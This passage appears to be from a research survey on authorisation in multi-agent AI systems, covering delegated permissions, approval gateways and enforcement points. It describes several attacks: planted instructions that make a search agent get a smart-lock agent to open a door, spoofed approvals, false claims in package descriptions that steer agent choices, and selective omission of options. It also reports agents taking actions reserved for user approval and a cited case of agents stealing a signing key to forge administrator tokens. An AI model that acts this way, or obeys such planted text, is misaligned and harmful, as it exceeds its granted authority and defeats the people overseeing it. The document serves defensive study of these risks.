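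DelegateGuard was tested on 45 attacks, each paired with an ordinary task, because a system that blocks everything would otherwise score perfectly. One open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and another did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations, the leak rate fell from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

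Attenuation can't remove every leak. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if an agent is allowed to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a check that ignores the content and quantity of the data can't prevent leaks there. For example, a code-review agent that is allowed to post comments on a public repository can put a secret in a comment.

### Messages that use the receiver's authority

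Even if the sender passes on no authority, the receiver may use its own to act on the message. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* with a household system built on AIOS-AutoGen, in which every agent receives every message. A user installs a third-party web search agent that has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search. The agent can't operate the lock, so it broadcasts a request for help, and the trusted smart-lock agent opens the door.

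Ji and colleagues got the same result with a benign search agent by planting the instruction in content that the agent retrieved.

Permission to send a message therefore has to be separate from permission to make the receiver use its authority. Otherwise, any agent in a broadcast system could use the permissions of all the others. In AgentCap, agents may exchange messages without gaining access to one another's tokens. But the smart-lock agent could still ask for a token in its own name, so attenuation wouldn't stop the attack. The system would need to check that the user's request justified unlocking the door.

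### Tracing the path behind a tool call

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in terms of the task. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that can fulfil the request q. An agent escalates privilege if it takes any action τ ∉ T_q, including sending a message to another agent. T_q is close to an ideal task grant, but in a real system it is rarely known in advance.

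SEAgent instead looks for suspicious flows of information. It builds a graph whose nodes are the user, agents, tools and databases, and adds edges for messages between agents, tool calls and tool results. Each node has fixed labels. For example, an agent is either trusted or unverified, and a tool has low, moderate or high sensitivity.

Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares the graph with the operator's rules. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool rated above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. In the household example, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. Another rule guards against planted web content by blocking paths from unverified external tools to sensitive tools that write data or execute actions.

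No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent. But these benchmarks mostly test single agents. The evidence for the multi-agent defence is the household case, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for multi-agent attacks.

It is also unclear how much SEAgent would interfere with legitimate multi-agent work. In travel and mortgage tasks, it achieved slightly more of the users' and system's combined goals than the comparison system, but the researchers had switched off its labels and policies for that test, so it couldn't have blocked a legitimate specialist. The rules are broad enough to block one, because a user who deliberately asked an unverified home assistant to unlock the door through the lock agent would create the same path as the attack. SEAgent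 also allows any call that no rule matches, so an operator who forgets a dangerous path leaves it open.

### Gaps in frameworks and standards

*Delegation Without Trust* examines whether existing software can confine an agent to the authority it is given, even when an attacker controls everything its model outputs. It considers four threats, in which an attacker misuses an agent's legitimate authority, steals a credential and uses it elsewhere, makes an agent obtain permissions its task doesn't need, or compromises a sub-agent that has overly broad access.

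The study derives eight requirements from these threats:

- a record that traces authority back to a person
- authority that can only shrink at each hand-over
- credentials that only the intended agent can use
- short-lived credentials
- automatic replacement of keys
- revocation that promptly reaches every enforcement point
- a complete, tamper-evident log
- enforcement outside the model

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification met some in part. For example, it restricts each token to one server but doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. In one of their comparisons, the protocol gets partial credit for revocation and key replacement, but in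 another it gets none.

None of the nine standards and token formats in the study meets all eight requirements. Macaroons and Biscuit, two token formats, suit delegation because a holder can add restrictions but not remove them. SPIFFE gives each running program a verifiable identity, which helps bind a credential to one agent. The study found no standard way to combine these features at each hand-over.

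Systems differ in whether an agent must contact the token's issuer each time it passes on work. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses Macaroons, which agents can narrow themselves, because the standard OAuth exchange requires another request to the issuer. *Delegation Without Trust* keeps that request, and its authorisation broker issues a narrower, short-lived token for each receiving agent and checks every tool call.

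The broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 direct attacks on its design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on the original credential. The size of that reduction depends on the simulation, because adding more irrelevant actions would increase the 8,100 without changing the 1.5.

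As with Hagverdiyev's scoped tokens, these tests show that the broker enforces limits, but not that anyone can choose the right ones. None of the tests used a live model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Authority that changes during a task

Delegation can fail even when nobody plants an instruction. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes three failures in a company's live AI platform, all caused by ordinary engineering decisions. In one, the software couldn't tie a user's session to a workspace, so it continued with access beyond that workspace. In another, the software reported that it had established the workspace limits when it hadn't. In the third, agent containers presented valid credentials although nobody had verified the software inside them. The engineers' general remedy was to stop any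 work whose limits couldn't be established.

A similar problem arises when authority changes partway through a task. Suppose an administrator loses their role while several agents are clearing support tickets. The system could check rights only at the start, which would let the agents continue with outdated permissions. It could check before every access, which might leave a task half finished. Or it could check before delivering the result, which keeps information from the former administrator but can't undo a refund the agents have already issued. Tallam favours checking at each access for fast-moving agents, but says the organisation must make the choice explicitly.

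A fast agent can make many unauthorised calls before even a short-lived credential expires. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with v × TTL, where v is the agent's speed and TTL is the credential's lifetime. An agent making 20 calls a second with a 60-second credential could make up to 1,200 calls after losing its authority. Requiring a fresh check after every n calls limits the number to n, however fast the agent works.

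Revocation also has to reach agents further down the chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of delegates that keep running after someone terminates their supervisor. DelegateGuard cancels every permission derived from a revoked one, so a queued worker can't resume with old authority.

An agent may also become compromised after delegating valid permissions. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) therefore distinguishes the maximum authority an agent was given, Dᵢ, from the authority it may currently use, Eᵢ(t), and requires Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ at all times. A security alert about one agent can restrict related agents above and below it in the chain without cancelling their credentials or affecting unrelated work. The method depends on a separate system to detect the compromise. Khan and Syed illustrate the method with worked examples instead of experiments.

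### Combining results from several agents

Limits on each agent's actions don't determine whether someone may see the combined result. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. One agent retrieves documents and another combines them. The retrieval agent can read the main deal files but not a committee's memo about a possible liability. Even if every retrieval is allowed, the system must still decide whether the analyst may see the summary. It must also tell the analyst that the summary is incomplete, or the missing memo could lead to a bad decision.

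*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler form of this problem. One agent might hold the digits 12 and another 34, neither of which reveals the access code 1234. A third agent can join them and try to send the code to someone not authorised to have it. When the software checked each piece separately, it allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions. When it checked the pieces together, it allowed none. In both versions, agents delivered the protected information in 459 of the 480 cases where they were supposed to.

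The combined check works only if the software can identify the record that the pieces form. When 15 agents each contributed part of a record, the software failed to identify it in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available. Under the study's rules, an unidentified record didn't trigger a block. The test scenarios were built to contain this problem, so the rates don't show how common it is in practice.

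Two other designs apply restrictions across the whole task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential records and then sending an external email. This works only if the operator lists, for every forbidden outcome, a combination of actions that the outcome requires, the list stays fixed during the session, and the software checks simultaneous actions one at a time. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches authority to the data itself, so when data is explicitly copied or combined, the result can't gain a permission that its sources never had.

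### Keeping specialists useful

An obvious objection to narrowing authority along a chain is that specialists may no longer be able to do their jobs. To measure both sides of this tradeoff, Zhang and colleagues pair a forbidden use of information with a permitted use that the task requires. Let D be 1 if the forbidden use happens and A be 1 if the permitted use succeeds. The system's score for the pair is

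C = (1 − D)A

A system scores 1 only if it blocks the forbidden use and completes the permitted one. A filter that judged only the type of content withheld most forbidden values but never scored 1, because it also prevented the permitted use of similar values. Identifying the particular piece of information, applying its permissions, and enforcing them in code raised the score to about 99%.

Strict controls can even help agents complete users' tasks. In 24 tool-use scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zhang and colleagues' controls reduced completed attacks from 21 to 0 and increased successful user tasks from 9 to 21. In one case, the unprotected agent created the calendar event the user wanted but also forwarded a private email, so it failed the task. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the intersection of agents' permissions.

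*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests agents on 600 office tasks that contain no attacks. In each task, agents are asked to prepare something, such as a batch of supplier payments, but certain actions, such as issuing the payments, are reserved for the user's approval. In systems with supervisors, agents took reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A single agent with the same tools took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks.

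Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first checked every pending call against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every model configuration and lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second used a policy that could only become narrower as it passed down the chain. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

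The objection is therefore serious for systems that narrow authority at every step. The difference probably arises because an early agent can remove a permission that a later specialist needs, and no later agent can restore it. The resolution algorithm avoids this by returning to the user's original grant at each hand-over, so a specialist can use a permission that the previous agent lacked if the request justifies it.

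That approach can still give a specialist more permissions than its part of the task requires. If a customer asks for a refund and a summary of her invoice, the original grant includes permission to issue the refund. An agent that only writes the summary shouldn't have that permission. Surapani and colleagues make a similar argument, that an agent with a "summarize" subtask shouldn't inherit write access. They describe narrowing permissions at each step as an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Narrowing works best where code can determine which permissions each step needs, such as when the steps come from a fixed plan.

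If a specialist needs a permission outside the original grant, the user has to approve that specific action. For more sensitive actions, the operator could require several people to agree, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation. The specialist can explain why it needs the permission, but its message can't count as approval.

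## Protecting the permission rules, and the harm that remains

The resolution algorithm limits a handler only if the handler has no way to change or avoid the limit. Selection and authorisation are therefore separate only under three conditions:

- No agent can write the rules. These include the permission table, the agent registry, the code that reads them, and the definitions of any terms the rules use.
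- No agent can give an approval that the rules require.
- No agent has a route to a protected resource that avoids the enforcement point.

On the support desk, an agent can change the permission table if the administration handler has write access to the file that holds it. An agent can give approvals if the system accepts a "yes" typed in a channel where agents also post. A billing handler with its own copy of the payment key can bypass the enforcement point. Any of these gaps lets planted text widen what agents can do. Researchers have shown that coding agents can alter one another's settings, so an operator can't assume that agents are unable to change the rules.

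### Agents that draft the rules

Writing permission rules is slow, so operators may want a model to draft them. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, examine this for dataspaces, where companies share data under machine-readable agreements and a policy takes effect when somebody publishes it. In their design, an agent may draft a policy, but a person reviews the draft before an approval service issues a single-use credential tied to that exact text. The publishing service accepts only a policy with a matching credential.

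Let M be the authorisation state, meaning the published policies and the registry of terms they use. Let Σ be the set of actions available to an agent. The proposition in the paper has four conditions:

1. Publishing is not in Σ.
2. The publishing service requires a credential from the approval service.
3. No finite sequence of actions in Σ produces that credential.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the data provider has stored at that moment.

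Then, for every finite sequence σ of actions in Σ,

M after σ = M before σ

and every right the agent holds after σ was in M when the system granted it. The proof is short. Only publishing changes M, and the agent can neither publish nor obtain the credential for it. The condition on agreements stops the agent from negotiating itself a right that M doesn't contain.

Lee and Lee call the proposition shallow by design, and they tested only the condition on agreements. Three of their twelve negotiations using existing dataspace software ended in an agreement, and all three agreements matched the provider's stored policy. Lee and Lee did not attack the publishing or approval services, but they cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents stole a package server's signing key and used it to forge administrator tokens. An agent that did the same to an approval service could publish its own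 rules.

The proposition also doesn't cover persuasion, as Lee and Lee acknowledge. For example, an agent might read a hostile support ticket and draft a change to the permission table, M, which a busy manager then approves. M would then contain what the attacker wanted even though no agent changed it, because the manager acted as a confused deputy.

To see how much a bad draft could change, the researchers made 90 single edits to a policy and calculated the effect of each on 344,512 possible requests. If published unchecked, 75 of the 90 edits would change what parties may do or weaken a duty, such as the duty to remove names before releasing data.

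Six of the edits only moved a data field, such as the recipient of a shipment, to a less sensitive class. The rule about which classes an agent may read didn't change, but it now let the agent read that field. A filter that compared the old and new policy text passed all six. The support desk would have the same weakness if a rule allowed refunds to "verified accounts" and an agent maintained the list of those accounts, so the list has to count as part of the rules.

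The proposed remedy is a filter that sends risky drafts to two reviewers. Under a narrow reading of its conditions, the filter missed 33 of the 69 policy-text edits that had an effect. Under a broad reading it missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. The study did not measure how often reviewers would reject a bad edit. In its simulations, a central review team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how often they submitted drafts. An operator with only a few rows in its table can avoid most of this burden by having staff write the rules, as Mellafe Zuvic recommends.

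### Approvals that an agent cannot produce

A person who approves a single action can also be misled about what it does. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. The second requirement comes from European payment rules, which link a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee.

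For the formal definition, let Reach(A) be everything that agent A controls. This includes its memory, its tools, the computer it runs on, any credentials stored there, and every channel it can read or write, including its chat with the user. Let Δ describe an effect completely, with the tool, all the arguments and the context. An approval mechanism is independent of the agent if, for every efficient attacker who controls Reach(A) and every honest user,

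Pr[some Δ runs that the user did not approve] is negligible

where "negligible" means too small for an attacker to exploit in practice. An effect also counts as approved if it stays within limits that the user signed earlier.

A "yes" in the agent's chat doesn't prove that the user approved an action, because the agent may be able to write it. A one-time code sent to a phone doesn't identify the action, so an attacker can use it to approve a different one. A phone prompt also fails if the agent wrote its text, because the user then approves the agent's description instead of the call itself.

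The paper's reference system, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate computer. A call that needs approval goes through these steps:

1. The gateway converts the proposed call into Δ and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of Δ changes.
2. It writes an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
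3. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message containing the digest, an approval number and a random value.
4. The gateway runs the stored Δ once. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them.

If the payer's note makes the billing handler refund to a new bank account, the card shows that account, whatever the handler's model writes about the refund.

In one test, the user asked for an email to her boss, and the hijacked agent added a blind copy to the attacker. Fifteen current language models, acting as approvers, all approved the action when they read the agent's description and all refused it when they read the card. Across all the attacks in this experiment, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

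No people took part, so these results don't show how often a tired employee would notice an extra address. With a simulated human approver, an agent that sent many requests still got a harmful one through in 45% to 60% of trials. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, although that prompt stops being independent if an attacker takes over the computer.

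Kodathala and colleagues also examined the approval features of ten agent runtimes. Of the eight mechanisms they could measure, four let another party change what ran after the approval. LangGraph was one of the four, because when a paused run resumes, it uses whatever arguments its saved state contains. A developer who adds a human-review step in LangGraph also has to prevent agents from accessing the saved state.

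### Routes around the enforcement point

ASU protects only the calls that pass through its gateway. To find out whether a restriction leaves other routes open, an operator has to examine outcomes instead of tools. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and identifies which combinations of participants (the assistant, the user or a model that reviews the assistant's actions) could bring about each one.

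Let X be the list of outcomes and X_C the outcomes that are possible under configuration C. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. The two main measures are

System authority = |X_C| / |X|

Authority separation = the average of m(x) over X_C

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a mode called Plan, for planning work before doing it. OpenCode's version blocks the main agent from using the built-in file editor, but the agent can still run shell commands and delegate to agents that may edit files. Plan therefore allowed the same 537 outcomes as OpenCode's ordinary Build mode, and the main agent could bring about all of them alone. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

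Removing the refund tool from a handler would be equally useless if the handler could run commands on a machine that holds the payment key.

An operator who looked only at system authority, the number of outcomes the whole system allows, would hardly notice the removal of the approval step. Codex's Full Access mode allowed 599 outcomes, only two more than the modes with a reviewer, but the share of possible outcomes that the assistant could reach alone rose from 53% in those modes to 100%.

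The separation measure scores review by a model the same as review by a person, so Codex scores 1.467 whether the user or a model reviews the assistant's requests. But planted text might mislead both the assistant and the reviewing model, and the blind-copy test shows how easily a reviewer goes wrong when it relies on the agent's description. The measures also weight every outcome equally and cover what a configuration permits, not how often a model would do it.

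### Harm through permitted choices

Suppose that all three conditions hold and every permission check works. For a request q, the handlers that can still start are

Eligible(q) = {h : Table[h] ∩ Rights(user) ∩ Grant(q) ≠ ∅}

The permission code accepts every handler in this set and has no basis for preferring one. If the set has several handlers, whoever influences the router can choose among them without breaking a rule.

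Suppose the support desk adds a disputes handler, which can also refund a duplicate charge but first opens a case that takes three weeks. If a note leads the router to send duplicate charges to disputes, the customer waits three weeks for money she should have had that day, even though her request justifies every call made in the process.

The attacker could also send the work to a handler that fails, perhaps because it lacks a tool or its service is down. The software can then send the original request back to the router, with the failed handler removed from the list. This adds no authority, but the software has to check what the failed handler completed. If that handler issued the refund and then crashed, a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

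A handler that fails but reports success is harder to catch. Code can confirm a refund by looking for the payment in the provider's records instead of relying on the handler's message, but there may be no such record for a summary or a piece of advice.

### False claims about a competing option

An attacker can influence which permitted option an agent chooses without giving it an instruction. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this by asking a coding agent to add one software package and showing it two fictional candidates. The first, connreef, had a more recent release and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The publisher of the second, poolwarden, falsely claimed in the package's description that connreef was frozen and that poolwarden was its maintained successor. The agent chose poolwarden.

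The user asked for a package without naming one, so the task grant has to allow either package. Knowing where the text came from doesn't help, because a genuine publisher wrote it through the ordinary channel. CaMeL failed here for this reason. It refused every choice under a strict policy and stopped none of the attacks under two looser ones.

The false claim determined 131 of the two models' 144 choices in the main tests. Across 13 other models, it succeeded in 50.7% of cases, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. GPT-5.5 was tested on only a third of the cases, but the claim also failed in all 72 cases of a separate test that recorded the model's tool calls.

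Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, which they call standing, without trying to determine whether the claim is true. Let s be the publisher, u the product that the claim is about, and p the property claimed. The claim is admissible if

s = u, or s ∈ Authority(p)

where Authority(p) is the set of parties that the platform allows to report on that property. Poolwarden may describe itself, but no registry has authorised it to report on connreef's maintenance, so its claim fails. The comparison is ordinary code. Before it can run, however, a language model has to extract the claim and its subject from the description.

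When a description contains an inadmissible claim, the system deletes the sentence containing it and has the agent choose again. This stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. On the 13 other models, the agent still chose the attacker's package in 10.3% of the cases where the attack had worked. Some of these choices did not depend on the claim, since the rate was still 6.6% after the researchers deleted the whole description.

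Labelling each description as a statement by its own publisher was a poor substitute for deletion, as all 72 attacks in the test still succeeded. The agents often repeated the attribution and then treated the claim as established.

The check wouldn't stop the self-promoting tool descriptions that Dai and colleagues generate, because a publisher has standing to make claims about its own product, even exaggerated ones. It also doesn't apply to a planted rule about how to choose, because such a rule isn't about any particular product. And it would remove a true security warning from a rival, unless the platform had authorised that rival to issue one.

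The honest text comes from real registries and shopping sites, but the researchers wrote the attacks, so the results don't show how common such claims are. The extraction step is also unstable. Two models screened the same 600 pairs of honest entries and flagged eight between them, but agreed on only two of those.

An agent registry could use the same check if it tied each description to a verified publisher. The check would remove a publisher's claim that a rival billing agent had shut down, but not a claim that its own billing agent was the best available.

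When the user's criterion is a field the platform controls, such as the date of the last release, code can make the comparison instead of the model. Telling the model which fields to use was not enough. One model still chose the attacker's package in 45 of 72 cases, sometimes after quoting both dates correctly.

### Options that the agent leaves out

An agent can also steer a choice by not mentioning an option. If the support desk may offer either a refund or account credit, a handler that mentions only the credit breaks no permission rule. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls this ability selection power and defines it as influence over which options exist, which ones the decision-maker sees and how the system presents them.

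The design takes most of these decisions away from the agent. Fixed code produces a deliberately broad list of candidates, which the agent cannot change. The agent scores each candidate and gives reasons. More code, called the governed reducer, then removes candidates that break a hard rule or score below a minimum. It keeps a mixture of types and draws the final options in a weighted lottery. An outside source fixes the random numbers before scoring starts and reveals them afterwards, so the agent can't adapt its scores to them. Presentation rules require the options to appear in random order, with arguments for and against each.

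The tests covered 15 financial tasks in which the candidates were themselves AI agents. An attack succeeded if it biased the options shown without triggering a block. With every limit switched on, attacks still succeeded 45.3% of the time. The paper also measures how far the system favours one candidate:

Selection risk = max over y of (P(y is among the options shown) − 1/|S|)

S is the set of options shown, and a value of zero would mean that no candidate had an advantage. The average was 0.814, so the most favoured candidate appeared in more than 81% of runs.

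De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the design gives an agent less influence than ordinary pipelines do and prevents the agent from guaranteeing an outcome. The results give little support for the comparison with ordinary pipelines, because no pipeline was tested without the controls. When individual controls were switched off, the attack success rate remained between 45.3% and 57.3%, and there were few runs of each combination. Two stricter configurations reduced the attack success rate to zero, but only by blocking every run.

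The tests leave out withholding because the agent doesn't write the first list of candidates and so can't omit one from it. But the reducer later discards candidates that score below a minimum, and the agent supplies the scores, so it can still remove an option by giving it a low score. The design reserves some room for exploration to counter this, but the tests include no attack that would show whether that works.

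The external list is still worth using. On the support desk, code could compute Eligible(q) from the permission table, and the router could rank those handlers without removing any. A lottery would work poorly because it would send some customers to the wrong handler. When the customer has a choice, such as between a refund and account credit, the software can show her both options in wording the operator wrote, whichever one the handler recommends.
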